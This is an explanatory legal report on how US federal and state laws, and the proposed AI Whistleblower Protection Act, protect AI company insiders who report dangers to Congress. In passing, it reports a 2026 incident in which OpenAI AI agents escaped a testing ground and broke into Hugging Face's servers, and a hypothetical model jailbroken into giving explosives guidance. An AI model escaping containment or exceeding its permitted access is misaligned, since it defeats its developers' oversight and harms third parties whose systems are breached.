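# Congress as a Protected Recipient of Disclosures by AI Company Insiders

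## Why AI company workers take concerns to Congress, and how a disclosure travels

Workers at companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes learn of dangers that nobody outside the company knows about, and some want to tell the United States Congress. An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or board member who knows non-public facts about the company. Congress can investigate an insider's report, question executives in public and change the law, but it cannot always protect the insider's job. A report is a protected disclosure only if a law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it, and the laws that protect people at AI companies have gaps. Lawyers call such punishment retaliation, and it can be dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, a lawsuit or any other harm the employer inflicts because of the disclosure.

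Most private-sector workers in the United States are employed at will, which means their employer may dismiss them at any time, for any reason or none, unless a contract, a statute or a court-made rule forbids that reason. No general federal law forbids dismissal for whistleblowing. Instead, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, Congress has made exceptions industry by industry. One statute protects railroad workers who report safety violations, and another protects people who process and transport food. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency for workplace safety, enforces more than 20 such laws, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress. Technology workers have no statute of their own. They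 may be able to use a broader law, such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, guidance from the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, a House office that advises members on dealing with whistleblowers.

Protection therefore depends on who the worker is, what the worker reports and to whom. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most civilian employees of the federal executive branch, who may report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even if nobody has broken a law. Statutes for private-sector workers generally protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Many laws protect a report only if it goes to a protected recipient, a person or body that the law names or covers. Some agencies welcome reports but cannot protect the people who make them. The Federal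 Trade Commission, for instance, cannot protect workers from retaliation for bringing it a complaint, and GAO found that OSHA cannot intervene in these cases either.

State law fills part of the gap. California, where most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered, forbids retaliation against workers who report a violation of any law to a government agency or inside the company. Courts in many states also bar employers from firing workers in violation of a clearly established public policy, though a worker often cannot predict how a court will apply that rule to their case.

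The remaining gap is a problem at AI companies because much of what insiders fear breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI imagines a company whose internal tests show that a model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. If the company keeps the result to itself, an employee who reports it may not be reporting a violation of any law. A 2025 California law protects some warnings of danger even if no law has been broken. But as Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, points out, the warnings must come from employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also concern a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, caused in one of a few ways listed in the law.

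A few companies hold the evidence. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, wrote that AI labs alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. Events at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, support this claim. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. A member of Congress wrote to the company after the breach, but its reply of 31 August did not mention those warnings, according to lawmakers quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026).

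### The OpenAI exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Public debate about AI insiders began with OpenAI's exit paperwork. In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. It combined a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids revealing a company's confidential information, with a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticizing the company, even with public or true information. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and employees violated the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke, could lose all vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Piper wrote that this equity was "likely worth millions of dollars", in a passage that software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

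Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. He was a researcher who had left OpenAI that April because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, while Gantt puts it at about $1.7 million. The equity made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to the blog post *OpenAI Exodus*. Refusing left him free to criticize the company, but a nondisclosure agreement still barred him from revealing its secrets.

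OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision, in a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then published leaked company documents, including one from April 2023 with Altman's signature, and Business Insider reported that the documents cast doubt on his denial. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms bound both sides, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

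The episode did not show whether a court would have upheld the contracts, but they could probably deter employees either way. Specialists told GAO that a broad nondisclosure agreement can keep employees quiet even when it is unenforceable, because they may not know that. The apology also did not change the law. American courts generally hold competent adults to what they sign, and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that AI companies can still block most kinds of whistleblowing by contract in most states.

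The retreat applied to criticism but not to confidentiality. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, raised the complaint about confidentiality in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who testified at a Senate hearing that September. The other six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

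They argued that AI companies know much that outsiders don't about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the risks are. The companies have weak obligations to share this with governments and none to share it with civil society. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, they said, employees are among the few people able to hold the companies to account, yet confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the company itself. They added that ordinary whistleblower law does not help, because it focuses on illegal activity and no law yet regulates many of the risks.

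The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

- to make and enforce no agreement that bans criticism over risk, and to withhold no vested economic benefit because of such criticism;
- to provide an anonymous channel to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise;
- to let employees raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, so long as trade secrets stay safe;
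- to refrain from retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They conceded that employees should first try an adequate anonymous channel, once one exists. They did not name Congress among the recipients. They were asking companies for promises, which a company can decline to make or later withdraw. Only legislation binds every company. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

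### Who receives a disclosure inside Congress

Insiders have reasons to approach Congress that do not depend on any whistleblowing bill. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblowing 101* lists the chance to prompt an investigation, to change the law and to reach the public through lawmakers' platforms. The chance to change the law matters a great deal in AI, because Congress can write rules against dangers that no existing rule forbids and that enforcement agencies can therefore do little about.

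Disclosures to Congress can go to individual members, their staff or committees. A single representative or senator can write to a company, speak on the floor or introduce a bill, but cannot alone issue a subpoena, an order that compels testimony or documents. The member's personal staff handle letters and calls from constituents, so an aide is often the first person to hear an insider's account. Committees have subpoena power and their own investigators. Some, such as the House Committee on Oversight, specialize in oversight, while authorizing committees write the laws for particular fields. GAO's *Whistleblowers* (2019), a study of how federal employees bring information to Congress, found that people typically approach oversight committees, their own representatives or senators, or authorizing committees, and often contact several offices at once.

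Every committee also has a majority staff and a minority staff. The majority, the party that controls the chamber, chairs the committee and largely decides which hearings it holds and which subpoenas it issues. The minority works under its senior member, the ranking member, and has weaker tools, such as letters and requests to GAO. In October 2026 twenty House Democrats, then in the minority, wrote to OpenAI about its dismissal of three safety researchers who had been in contact with an outside safety group. Constantin reports that they asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November, but they had no subpoena to back the deadline. GAO wrote its 2026 report on nondisclosure agreements at the request of Jan Schakowsky, the ranking member of a House subcommittee on commerce, and her colleague Lori Trahan.

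GAO can also hear from insiders directly. Its FraudNet service collects allegations of fraud, waste and mismanagement in federal programs and may pass them to inspectors general or law enforcement. It is a poor fit for concerns about a dangerous private product unless federal money is involved. The Whistleblower Ombuds gives advice but cannot accept disclosures.

*Working with Policymakers as a Whistleblower* (2022), a guide from the whistleblower support group The Signals Network, gives three usual grounds for approaching a particular member of Congress: the member leads on the issue, leads on whistleblower protection, or represents the place where the insider lives or works. Frances Haugen, who exposed internal research at Facebook, worked with the offices of members who focused on technology and sat on the relevant committees.

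### From first contact to the employer's response

Suppose the employee in the explosives example decides to tell Congress. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress* recommends consulting a lawyer first. At the first meeting with a congressional office, the employee should give a short summary with a timeline, explain the consequences for the public and say what Congress could do. The employee and the office should also agree on ground rules for confidentiality and the use of evidence. The employee should not hand over documents at this point, but should list the ones Congress could request, such as the test report and the messages in which managers decided to withhold it. The congressional office may still decline, because no rule obliges it to work with an insider. A staff member in one such office told GAO that it can receive hundreds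 of disclosures a year.

If the office goes ahead, its staff check the account by asking how the employee learned of the test, whether colleagues can corroborate it and whether any other body already has the information. Oversight staff told GAO that a phone call helps them judge credibility and seriousness. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress’ Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* urges House offices to look for ways to confirm the facts without leading anyone back to the source.

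Protecting an insider's identity takes more than leaving out a name. In its *Infosec Guidance*, the same office warns that whistleblowers' "facts are their signature". If six people saw the explosives result, an accurate description of it narrows the suspects to six. With some exceptions, House rules forbid members and staff to publicly identify someone who has made a protected disclosure to Congress, or to reveal details that would identify the person, without prior written consent. According to The Signals Network, an insider who works with a Senate office has no guarantee that the office can keep their identity secret.

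The office then decides what to do with the information. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practices for Working with Whistleblowers* (2025), a training manual, suggests a briefing from the employer, an oversight letter with a request for documents, a press release or floor statement, a hearing, and new legislation. The office can also refer the information to an agency or prosecutor with power to investigate or enforce. It does not have to do any of these things, even when the insider alleges a crime. For the explosives test, a referral might lead nowhere because the company may not have broken any law, so the letter and the hearing matter more.

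The employer may respond at any point after it suspects a leak. Besides dismissing the employee, it can open an internal investigation, accuse the employee of stealing documents, sue for defamation or damage the employee's reputation with other firms. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds notes that anti-retaliation laws generally cover harms in employment, such as demotion, but largely do not cover retaliatory lawsuits or criminal complaints. Even workers protected by a statute rarely obtain a formal finding of retaliation. GAO reports that 891 retaliation complaints to OSHA ended in the worker's favor in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 868 were settled, and only 23 led OSHA to find reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated. The employee who reported the explosives test could use the OSHA process only if the report fell under one of the statutes that OSHA enforces.

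## Which existing laws protect a private-sector worker who tells Congress

Some federal whistleblower laws name members and committees of Congress as recipients of a report, some protect only testimony, and many do not mention Congress.

The table covers the federal laws most relevant to private-sector workers, starting with those that name members or committees of Congress. It follows the wording in the Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026). For the antitrust law, it also uses a definition that the compilation omits but FindLaw reproduces.

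| Law | Workers covered | Subject of the report | How Congress is named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (18 USC 1514A) | Employees of listed companies, their consolidated subsidiaries and their contractors | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud; breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules; fraud against shareholders | "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress" |
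| Anti-Money Laundering Act (31 USC 5323) | Anyone who reports a covered violation | Money laundering and related financial violations | "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress" |
| Antitrust law (15 USC 7a-3) | Employees, contractors, subcontractors and agents | Conspiracies to restrain trade, such as price-fixing, and connected crimes | "Federal Government", defined to include members and committees |
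| General contractor law (41 USC 4712) | Employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees | Waste, abuse or law-breaking tied to federal contracts or funds; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | "A Member of Congress or a representative of a committee of Congress" |
| Defense and NASA contractor law (10 USC 4701) | The same groups, for Defense Department and NASA work | The same subjects, for those two agencies | The same words |
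| Intelligence contractor law (50 USC 3234) | Employees of contractors to intelligence agencies | Violations of federal law, mismanagement, waste, abuse, or a substantial and specific danger | Only the congressional intelligence committees and their members |
| Rail law (49 USC 20109) and transit law (6 USC 1142) | Employees of railroads, transit agencies and their contractors | Safety or security violations; misuse of public safety funds | Any member, any committee, or the Government Accountability Office |
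| Tax whistleblower law (26 USC 7623) | Employees generally | Underpaid tax and tax fraud | "the United States Congress" |
| Nuclear law (42 USC 5851) | Employees of nuclear licensees, their contractors and the federal nuclear agencies | Existing or proposed provisions of nuclear law | "testified before Congress" |
| Pipeline law (49 USC 60129) | Current and former employees of pipeline operators and contractors | Existing or proposed provisions of pipeline safety law | "testimony before Congress"; also information given to the "Federal Government" |
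| Aviation (49 USC 42121), food (21 USC 399d) and consumer product (15 USC 2087) laws | Employees of companies in each field | Violations of the field's safety laws | Only "Federal Government" |
| Motor vehicle law (49 USC 30171) | Employees of manufacturers, part suppliers and dealerships | Vehicle defects and breaches of safety rules | Not named; the recipients are the employer and the Secretary of Transportation |
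| Dodd-Frank Act (15 USC 78u-6) | People who report to the SEC | Violations of securities law | Not named; the worker must report to the SEC |

### Why the wording matters

Insiders often speak first to a congressional aide, and most of these laws are unclear about whether that is protected. Sarbanes-Oxley lists members and committees of Congress but not their staff. A court would probably treat a report to a senator's aide as a report to the senator, because aides gather such information on the senator's behalf.

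The general and defense contractor laws less clearly protect disclosures to a member's personal aides. They list representatives of a committee but not of a member, so an employer could argue that Congress left out personal aides on purpose. The economic stimulus law of 2009, which protected workers at employers that received stimulus money, avoided this problem because its list of recipients included members of Congress and ended with "or their representatives". Under the contractor laws, a worker can reduce the risk by addressing the disclosure to the senator by name or by taking it to committee staff.

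Protection for giving information does not always extend to helping with an investigation. The Anti-Money Laundering Act protects a bank employee who tells a member of Congress about suspicious transfers. Protection is less certain if a House committee then opens an inquiry and the employee helps its investigators interpret records that someone else supplied, because the Act's clause on assisting investigations names only those of the Treasury and Justice Departments. The employee could still argue that each explanation was new information given to a committee. Sarbanes-Oxley is clearer because it covers assistance with an investigation by any member or committee of Congress.

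Laws that protect testimony do not cover less formal contacts. For example, a nuclear plant worker who describes a fault to an aide over the phone has not "testified before Congress". The nuclear law's clause on Congress also covers only testimony already given, although the law protects a worker who "is about to testify" in certain enforcement proceedings. A worker fired just before a congressional hearing would have to rely on a vaguer clause about actions that carry out the purposes of nuclear law. The pipeline law expressly covers testimony that a worker is about to give to Congress.

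Both laws cover testimony about proposed provisions, a protection that would help AI insiders if they had it. A nuclear worker can tell a committee that the law needs a new safety rule without alleging that anyone broke an existing one. The rail law also has a separate clause that protects "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition". That clause doesn't require a violation or specify a recipient, so a report to Congress fits its wording. No equivalent federal clause covers AI companies.

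Where a statute mentions only the "Federal Government", the ordinary meaning of the phrase includes Congress. The antitrust definition supports that reading, but an employer could argue that Congress writes such a definition when it wants to include itself. The motor vehicle law's reporting clause protects an engineer who tells the Secretary of Transportation about a defect in a self-driving system, but not one who tells only a senator.

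The Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect a worker who has told only Congress, because the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. The Supreme Court applied that definition strictly in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). A real estate company fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he reported suspected securities violations to senior management but not to the SEC. The Court held unanimously that the ban did not protect him.

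To qualify for Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation, a worker must have reported to the SEC before the employer retaliates. Dodd-Frank then also covers disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, including reports of fraud to members of Congress. The worker can sue in federal court without going to the Labor Department first, and can recover double back pay.

### How a worker brings a claim

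Sarbanes-Oxley is a useful model because it uses the aviation law's burden of proof, as do the rail, trucking and antitrust laws. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1514A, a worker has 180 days from the retaliation, or from learning of it, to file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor. OSHA investigates these complaints for the Labor Department.

The worker must show that the disclosure was a contributing factor in the employer's action. If a manager fires an engineer partly for missing deadlines and partly for calling a Senate office, the engineer meets this standard by proving that the call played some part. The company can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer over the deadlines alone. That is a heavier burden than the usual civil standard, which requires a party to show only that its account is more likely true than not. In *Murray v. UBS Securities*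 (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that a worker does not also have to prove that the employer acted with retaliatory intent.

If OSHA finds reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, the Labor Department issues a preliminary order, which can reinstate the worker. Either side then has 30 days to object and request a hearing, but an objection does not suspend reinstatement. The worker can take the case to federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint and the worker did not cause the delay in bad faith. The court considers the case afresh, and either side can request a jury trial.

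A worker who wins is entitled to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole". This includes reinstatement with the same seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, such as legal fees. An AI engineer paid largely in shares could argue that this relief covers lost stock grants, though the statute does not mention them. An employer cannot use a contract to remove these rights or to send the dispute to private arbitration.

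The deadline for a retaliation complaint depends on the law. The Occupational Safety and Health Act allows 30 days, the aviation law 90 days and the contractor laws three years. A worker can bring a Dodd-Frank claim in court up to six years after the retaliation, or later in some cases. A worker who is unsure which law applies should therefore file by the shortest deadline.

Like most anti-retaliation laws, Sarbanes-Oxley mainly covers harms in employment. The Anti-Money Laundering Act also bans blacklisting and discrimination after employment ends. As the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds points out, retaliation can damage the career of a whistleblower's spouse, and an organization that exposes wrongdoing may face reprisals. Most federal whistleblower laws give neither the spouse nor the organization any rights.

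### One disclosure at three companies

In the earlier example, an AI company's model gives effective guidance on using conventional explosives in terrorist attacks. An engineer who saw the test results describes them to a senator's staff, and the company fires the engineer. Whether existing law protects the engineer depends heavily on what kind of company it is.

#### A private company with no relevant contract

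An engineer who tells Congress about a dangerous chatbot probably has no federal claim if the company is privately owned and has no federal contracts or grants. Sarbanes-Oxley does not apply unless the company works as a contractor for a publicly listed one. The whistleblower laws for federal contractors and grantees do not apply either, nor do those covering railroads, pipelines and tax fraud. The engineer would have to rely on state law. The pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act is meant to fill this gap.

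The result could change if the company had also broken a law with its own whistleblower provision. For example, if it had lied about the test to its private investors, Dodd-Frank would protect the engineer for reporting securities fraud to the SEC, but not for telling only the senator's staff.

#### A Pentagon contractor

The engineer's position is much stronger at a company with a Defense Department contract. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Government Contractors and Grantees Whistleblowing* notes that one statute covers Defense Department and NASA contracts and another covers other agencies' contracts. Both protect employees who report what they reasonably believe is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", so the engineer does not have to show that the company broke a law.

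On the better reading, the danger a worker reports need not relate to the contract. Under section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code, the mismanagement, abuse of authority and violations of law that a worker may report must all relate to a federal contract or grant, but the phrase about danger has no such condition. The defense law separates danger even more clearly by listing it as its own item. In the 2009 stimulus law, Congress protected reports of danger only if the danger was "related to the implementation or use of covered funds". Congress evidently knew how to require a link to federal money, and it did not do so in the contractor laws.

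Both laws protect an "employee of a contractor", not just an employee who works on the contract, so their wording favors the engineer. The company could still reasonably argue that the laws exist to police public contracts, and that the inspectors general who receive the complaints oversee agencies, not commercial products. A court might find this persuasive if the engineer worked only on a consumer chatbot.

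The danger must still be substantial and specific. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a case about a federal employee, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. A repeatable test showing that a released model helps bombers would fit these factors well, but an engineer's prediction that some future model might escape human control would be harder to fit, even if sincere.

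Some AI lab staff may therefore already have federal protection for telling Congress about dangers that break no law. In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced awards worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's awards were "other transaction" agreements, which are flexible arrangements for developing prototypes and are exempt from many ordinary contracting rules. The contractor laws list contractors, subcontractors, grantees and subgrantees, but not companies with this kind of agreement. OpenAI's award also went to a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector, so an engineer employed by another part of the group might not count as the contractor's employee. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly covers many subsidiaries of listed companies, but the contractor laws have no similar clause for a contractor's affiliates.

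Under the general contractor law, agencies must ensure that contractors tell their employees in writing about these rights. Staff can treat such a notice as a sign that the company accepts that the law applies to it, though a missing notice does not prove the opposite.

Protection is much narrower for intelligence work. The general contractor law does not cover a disclosure by an intelligence contractor's employee if it relates to an intelligence agency's activities or if the employee discovered the information while providing services to such an agency. The defense law has a similar exclusion. The exclusion would apply if the engineer found the explosives problem while adapting the model for the National Security Agency. It should not apply merely because the company also serves that agency, if the engineer found the problem during routine commercial testing.

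In that second case the engineer could use the intelligence contractor law, which also covers substantial and specific dangers. But the senator would have to sit on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Enforcement is weaker, because the statute leaves it to the president and does not give the engineer an express right to sue. None of these laws gives the engineer a new right to reveal classified information.

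An engineer not affected by the exclusion would complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, not to OSHA. The inspector general normally has 180 days to investigate, and the head of the agency then has 30 days to decide. If the agency refuses relief or takes too long, the engineer can sue the company and ask for a jury. The contributing-factor standard applies here too, and under the general contractor law the engineer can meet it with evidence that the official responsible for the dismissal knew of the disclosure and acted soon afterward. A government official's request to fire the engineer does not excuse the company unless the official had authority to give a binding order and did so.

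The main remaining weakness is that the engineer spoke to a senator's personal staff, whom the statute does not mention. Its wording would have clearly covered a report to the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

#### A listed company that misled investors

At a listed company, Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports of fraud but not of danger alone, so it probably does not apply if the engineer tells the senator's staff only that the model helps bombers. If the company had told shareholders that its tests had found no serious potential for misuse, however, the engineer could report that the statement was false. That report would be protected if the engineer reasonably believed that the company had committed securities fraud or another violation on the Act's list, even if the belief turned out to be mistaken.

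An engineer in this position would do well to explain the danger and the misleading statement together, and say why the statement mattered to investors. The company might later claim it fired the engineer for revealing the test result, not for alleging fraud. The contributing-factor standard makes that defense harder, because the fraud allegation only has to have played a part in the decision.

Among major AI developers, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed companies, and Google DeepMind belongs to one, Alphabet. A company that began as a private startup, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, comes under the Act in its own right once it has registered shares or must file regular reports with the SEC after a public offering. Raising billions of dollars from private investors does not by itself have that effect.

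Employees of private companies may be protected if their employer is a contractor for a public company. The two plaintiffs in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) had worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds, which filed reports with the SEC but had no employees. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's contractors as well as the company's own employees. The dissenting justices objected that this reading could cover a babysitter whose employer works for a public company.

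The majority in *Lawson* did not decide how far the protection extends beyond cases like that one. An engineer at a private AI lab that supplies a listed company could rely on the decision, and would have the strongest claim if the reported fraud affected the listed company's shareholders. A report that the lab had deceived only its own private investors would be much further from the facts of *Lawson*.

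### What state law adds

Where the engineer at the private company works may matter more than the senator's committee. California has two relevant laws, and neither clearly covers this disclosure. The general one, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports to government agencies and also protects a worker who gives information to, or testifies before, "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry". A congressional committee holding a hearing fits those words well, but a senator's aide who takes a phone call before any inquiry has begun does not. In either case, the worker must have reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke a law or regulation, and the explosives test may not give the engineer such cause.

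SB 53, a 2025 California law that covers some dangers that break no law, protects disclosures to the state attorney general, to "a federal authority", and to people inside the company who have authority over the worker or can investigate the problem. The law doesn't define "a federal authority", so a worker who told Congress could argue that the phrase includes it, because Congress is a federal body with authority to investigate. The company could answer that the phrase means agencies that enforce the law, because it appears next to the attorney general. Until a court decides, a California worker who wants to rely on SB 53 would be safer reporting to the attorney general as well as to Congress.

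The law's threshold of harm is a bigger problem. The risk-management employees whom SB 53 protects must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the law's transparency rules or that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". That term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

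The incident must also take one of a few forms:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The list does not include help with conventional explosives, even if an attack could kill hundreds of people. The engineer would have a claim under SB 53 only if they could connect the test to a listed form of harm or to a breach of the transparency rules.

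Some states protect warnings of danger more broadly. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Illinois protects any employee who in good faith discloses an employer's activity that poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees, former employees and individual independent contractors who tell a "public body" about a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger. It defines "public body" to include Congress and "any member or employee thereof", so it covers reports to congressional aides, which the federal laws leave unclear.

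An engineer at a New York AI company could therefore take the explosives result to a senator's staff and be protected, even if the company had no federal contract and had broken no law. Before going to a public body, however, New York requires the worker to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. The worker can skip this step in cases such as when the danger is imminent and serious, or when the worker reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence or reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not act. If the engineer's managers had seen the test and decided to suppress it, that last exception would probably apply.

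## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and competing proposals

The engineer at the private company has no clear federal claim if punished for telling a senator's staff about the explosives test. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably provide one. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it as S. 1792 in May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 3460.

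Grassley had already challenged OpenAI over its exit agreements in 2024, when he wrote to Sam Altman about nondisclosure agreements that allegedly broke the law, according to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. He later said in an interview that AI whistleblowers had come to him to "say that things aren't right", the Whistleblowers Blog reported. The bill's supporters include the National Employment Law Project, the National Consumers League, Public Knowledge and The Signals Network, according to his office.

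### What a worker could report

The bill covers two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability," a security lapse that could let someone acquire emerging AI technology, by theft or other means. The technology must be roughly as capable as the best systems of the time. An engineer could therefore report that outsiders might be able to copy the company's newest model, without showing that anyone had tried. The same weakness in a much older model's security might not qualify.

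An "AI violation" can take either of two forms:

- a violation of federal law that relates to the development, deployment or use of AI, or that happens in the course of it;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The clause on federal law is so broad that it arguably covers an AI company underpaying the staff who label its training data, and employers could fairly object that this has little to do with AI safety. The clause on danger matters more to AI insiders because it applies even when no one has broken a law.

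Sayidali and colleagues apply the danger clause to the Hugging Face break-in, imagining an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's system might escape its test environment and warned the government. Existing law might not protect that employee. Under the bill, the flaw in the test environment would probably not count as a security vulnerability, because the risk was that the system would escape rather than that somebody would acquire it. The employee would have to rely on the danger clause and argue that OpenAI had not responded properly.

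The bill's definition of an artificial system excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. A company could argue that this exclusion applies to a chatbot built into office software, and the worker could reply that the danger came from the underlying model. Another part of the definition of AI covers machine learning techniques, with no exception for common products.

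### Who could report, and to whom

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for work, whether or not the company is listed on a stock exchange or has a federal contract. Board members' protection is less certain, because a director is not usually an employee or an independent contractor.

Employers could not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass these workers, or discriminate against them in the terms of their employment or "post-employment". The word "post-employment" could help people in the position of OpenAI's former staff in 2024. If a company canceled a former employee's vested equity for warning a committee about a danger, the former employee could argue that this was discrimination after employment. The bill would not protect public criticism of the company.

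A worker could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress". The worker would not have to tell the company first or choose a member with responsibility for AI. A mistaken report would still qualify if the worker reasonably believed it.

The bill does not mention congressional staff. A call to a senator's aide would probably be protected, as under Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding the stimulus law's words "or their representatives".

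Committee staff are a safer choice because the bill separately protects workers who assist "any investigation of Congress" into the same kinds of problem. An engineer who helped a committee's investigators interpret test results someone else had supplied would be covered. However, a single senator's inquiry or a hearing on a proposed law might not count as an investigation of Congress. A witness at such a hearing could still claim protection for giving information to a committee, but only if the testimony concerned a vulnerability or violation. A researcher who testified only that Congress should license powerful models would have no protection, whereas the nuclear law covers testimony about proposed rules.

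The bill also protects reports to a supervisor, or to anyone at the company whom the worker reasonably believes can investigate or fix the problem. This matters even to workers who intend to approach Congress, because many will first raise the problem with a manager. Dodd-Frank did not protect Paul Somers when he had reported only to management.

### How a worker would enforce the bill

A worker would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, which would apply the aviation law's procedures and contributing-factor standard. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker could take the case to federal court on the same terms as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

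The bill generally allows a worker six years from the retaliation to sue, but the worker must first complain to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, and the aviation procedures it borrows allow only 90 days, so a worker who waited a year might lose the right to sue. Sarbanes-Oxley borrows the same procedures but replaces the 90 days with 180.

A worker who won a claim under the bill would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. Sarbanes-Oxley provides only single back pay. No contract could waive or alter the worker's rights, and the employer could not require arbitration or mediation before the worker sought relief.

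### What "lawful act" leaves open

The bill protects a worker only for a "lawful act", a term it does not define. If the engineer breaches a confidentiality agreement by copying the explosives test report to a personal drive, and then gives it to a committee, the company could argue that the copying was unlawful and that the engineer therefore has no protection.

The engineer would have a good counterargument if the copying breached only the contract. Breach of contract is not a crime, and under the bill a contract cannot alter the rights the bill creates. If breaching a confidentiality agreement made a disclosure unlawful, any company could evade the bill by drafting a broad agreement.

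The engineer's position would be weaker if the copying also violated another law, such as trade secret law. Federal trade secret law gives immunity to people who reveal a secret to a government official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The explosives test may not involve a violation, so Congress could protect reports of lawful dangers and still leave workers open to trade secret claims over the documents that prove them.

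The company could also say that it fired the engineer for copying files, not for talking to Congress, but it would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer for the copying alone. An engineer who describes the report and lets the committee request it avoids much of this dispute.

### What "failure to appropriately respond" makes a worker prove

Federal employees can report a substantial and specific danger without saying how their agency responded. Under S. 1792, an AI worker would also have to report that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that this condition is new to federal whistleblower law. They propose amendments on behalf of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment,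 a think tank.

Critics argue that a worker would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and courts could take years to settle what the term means. Until then, a company could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, as proof that the worker was not protected.

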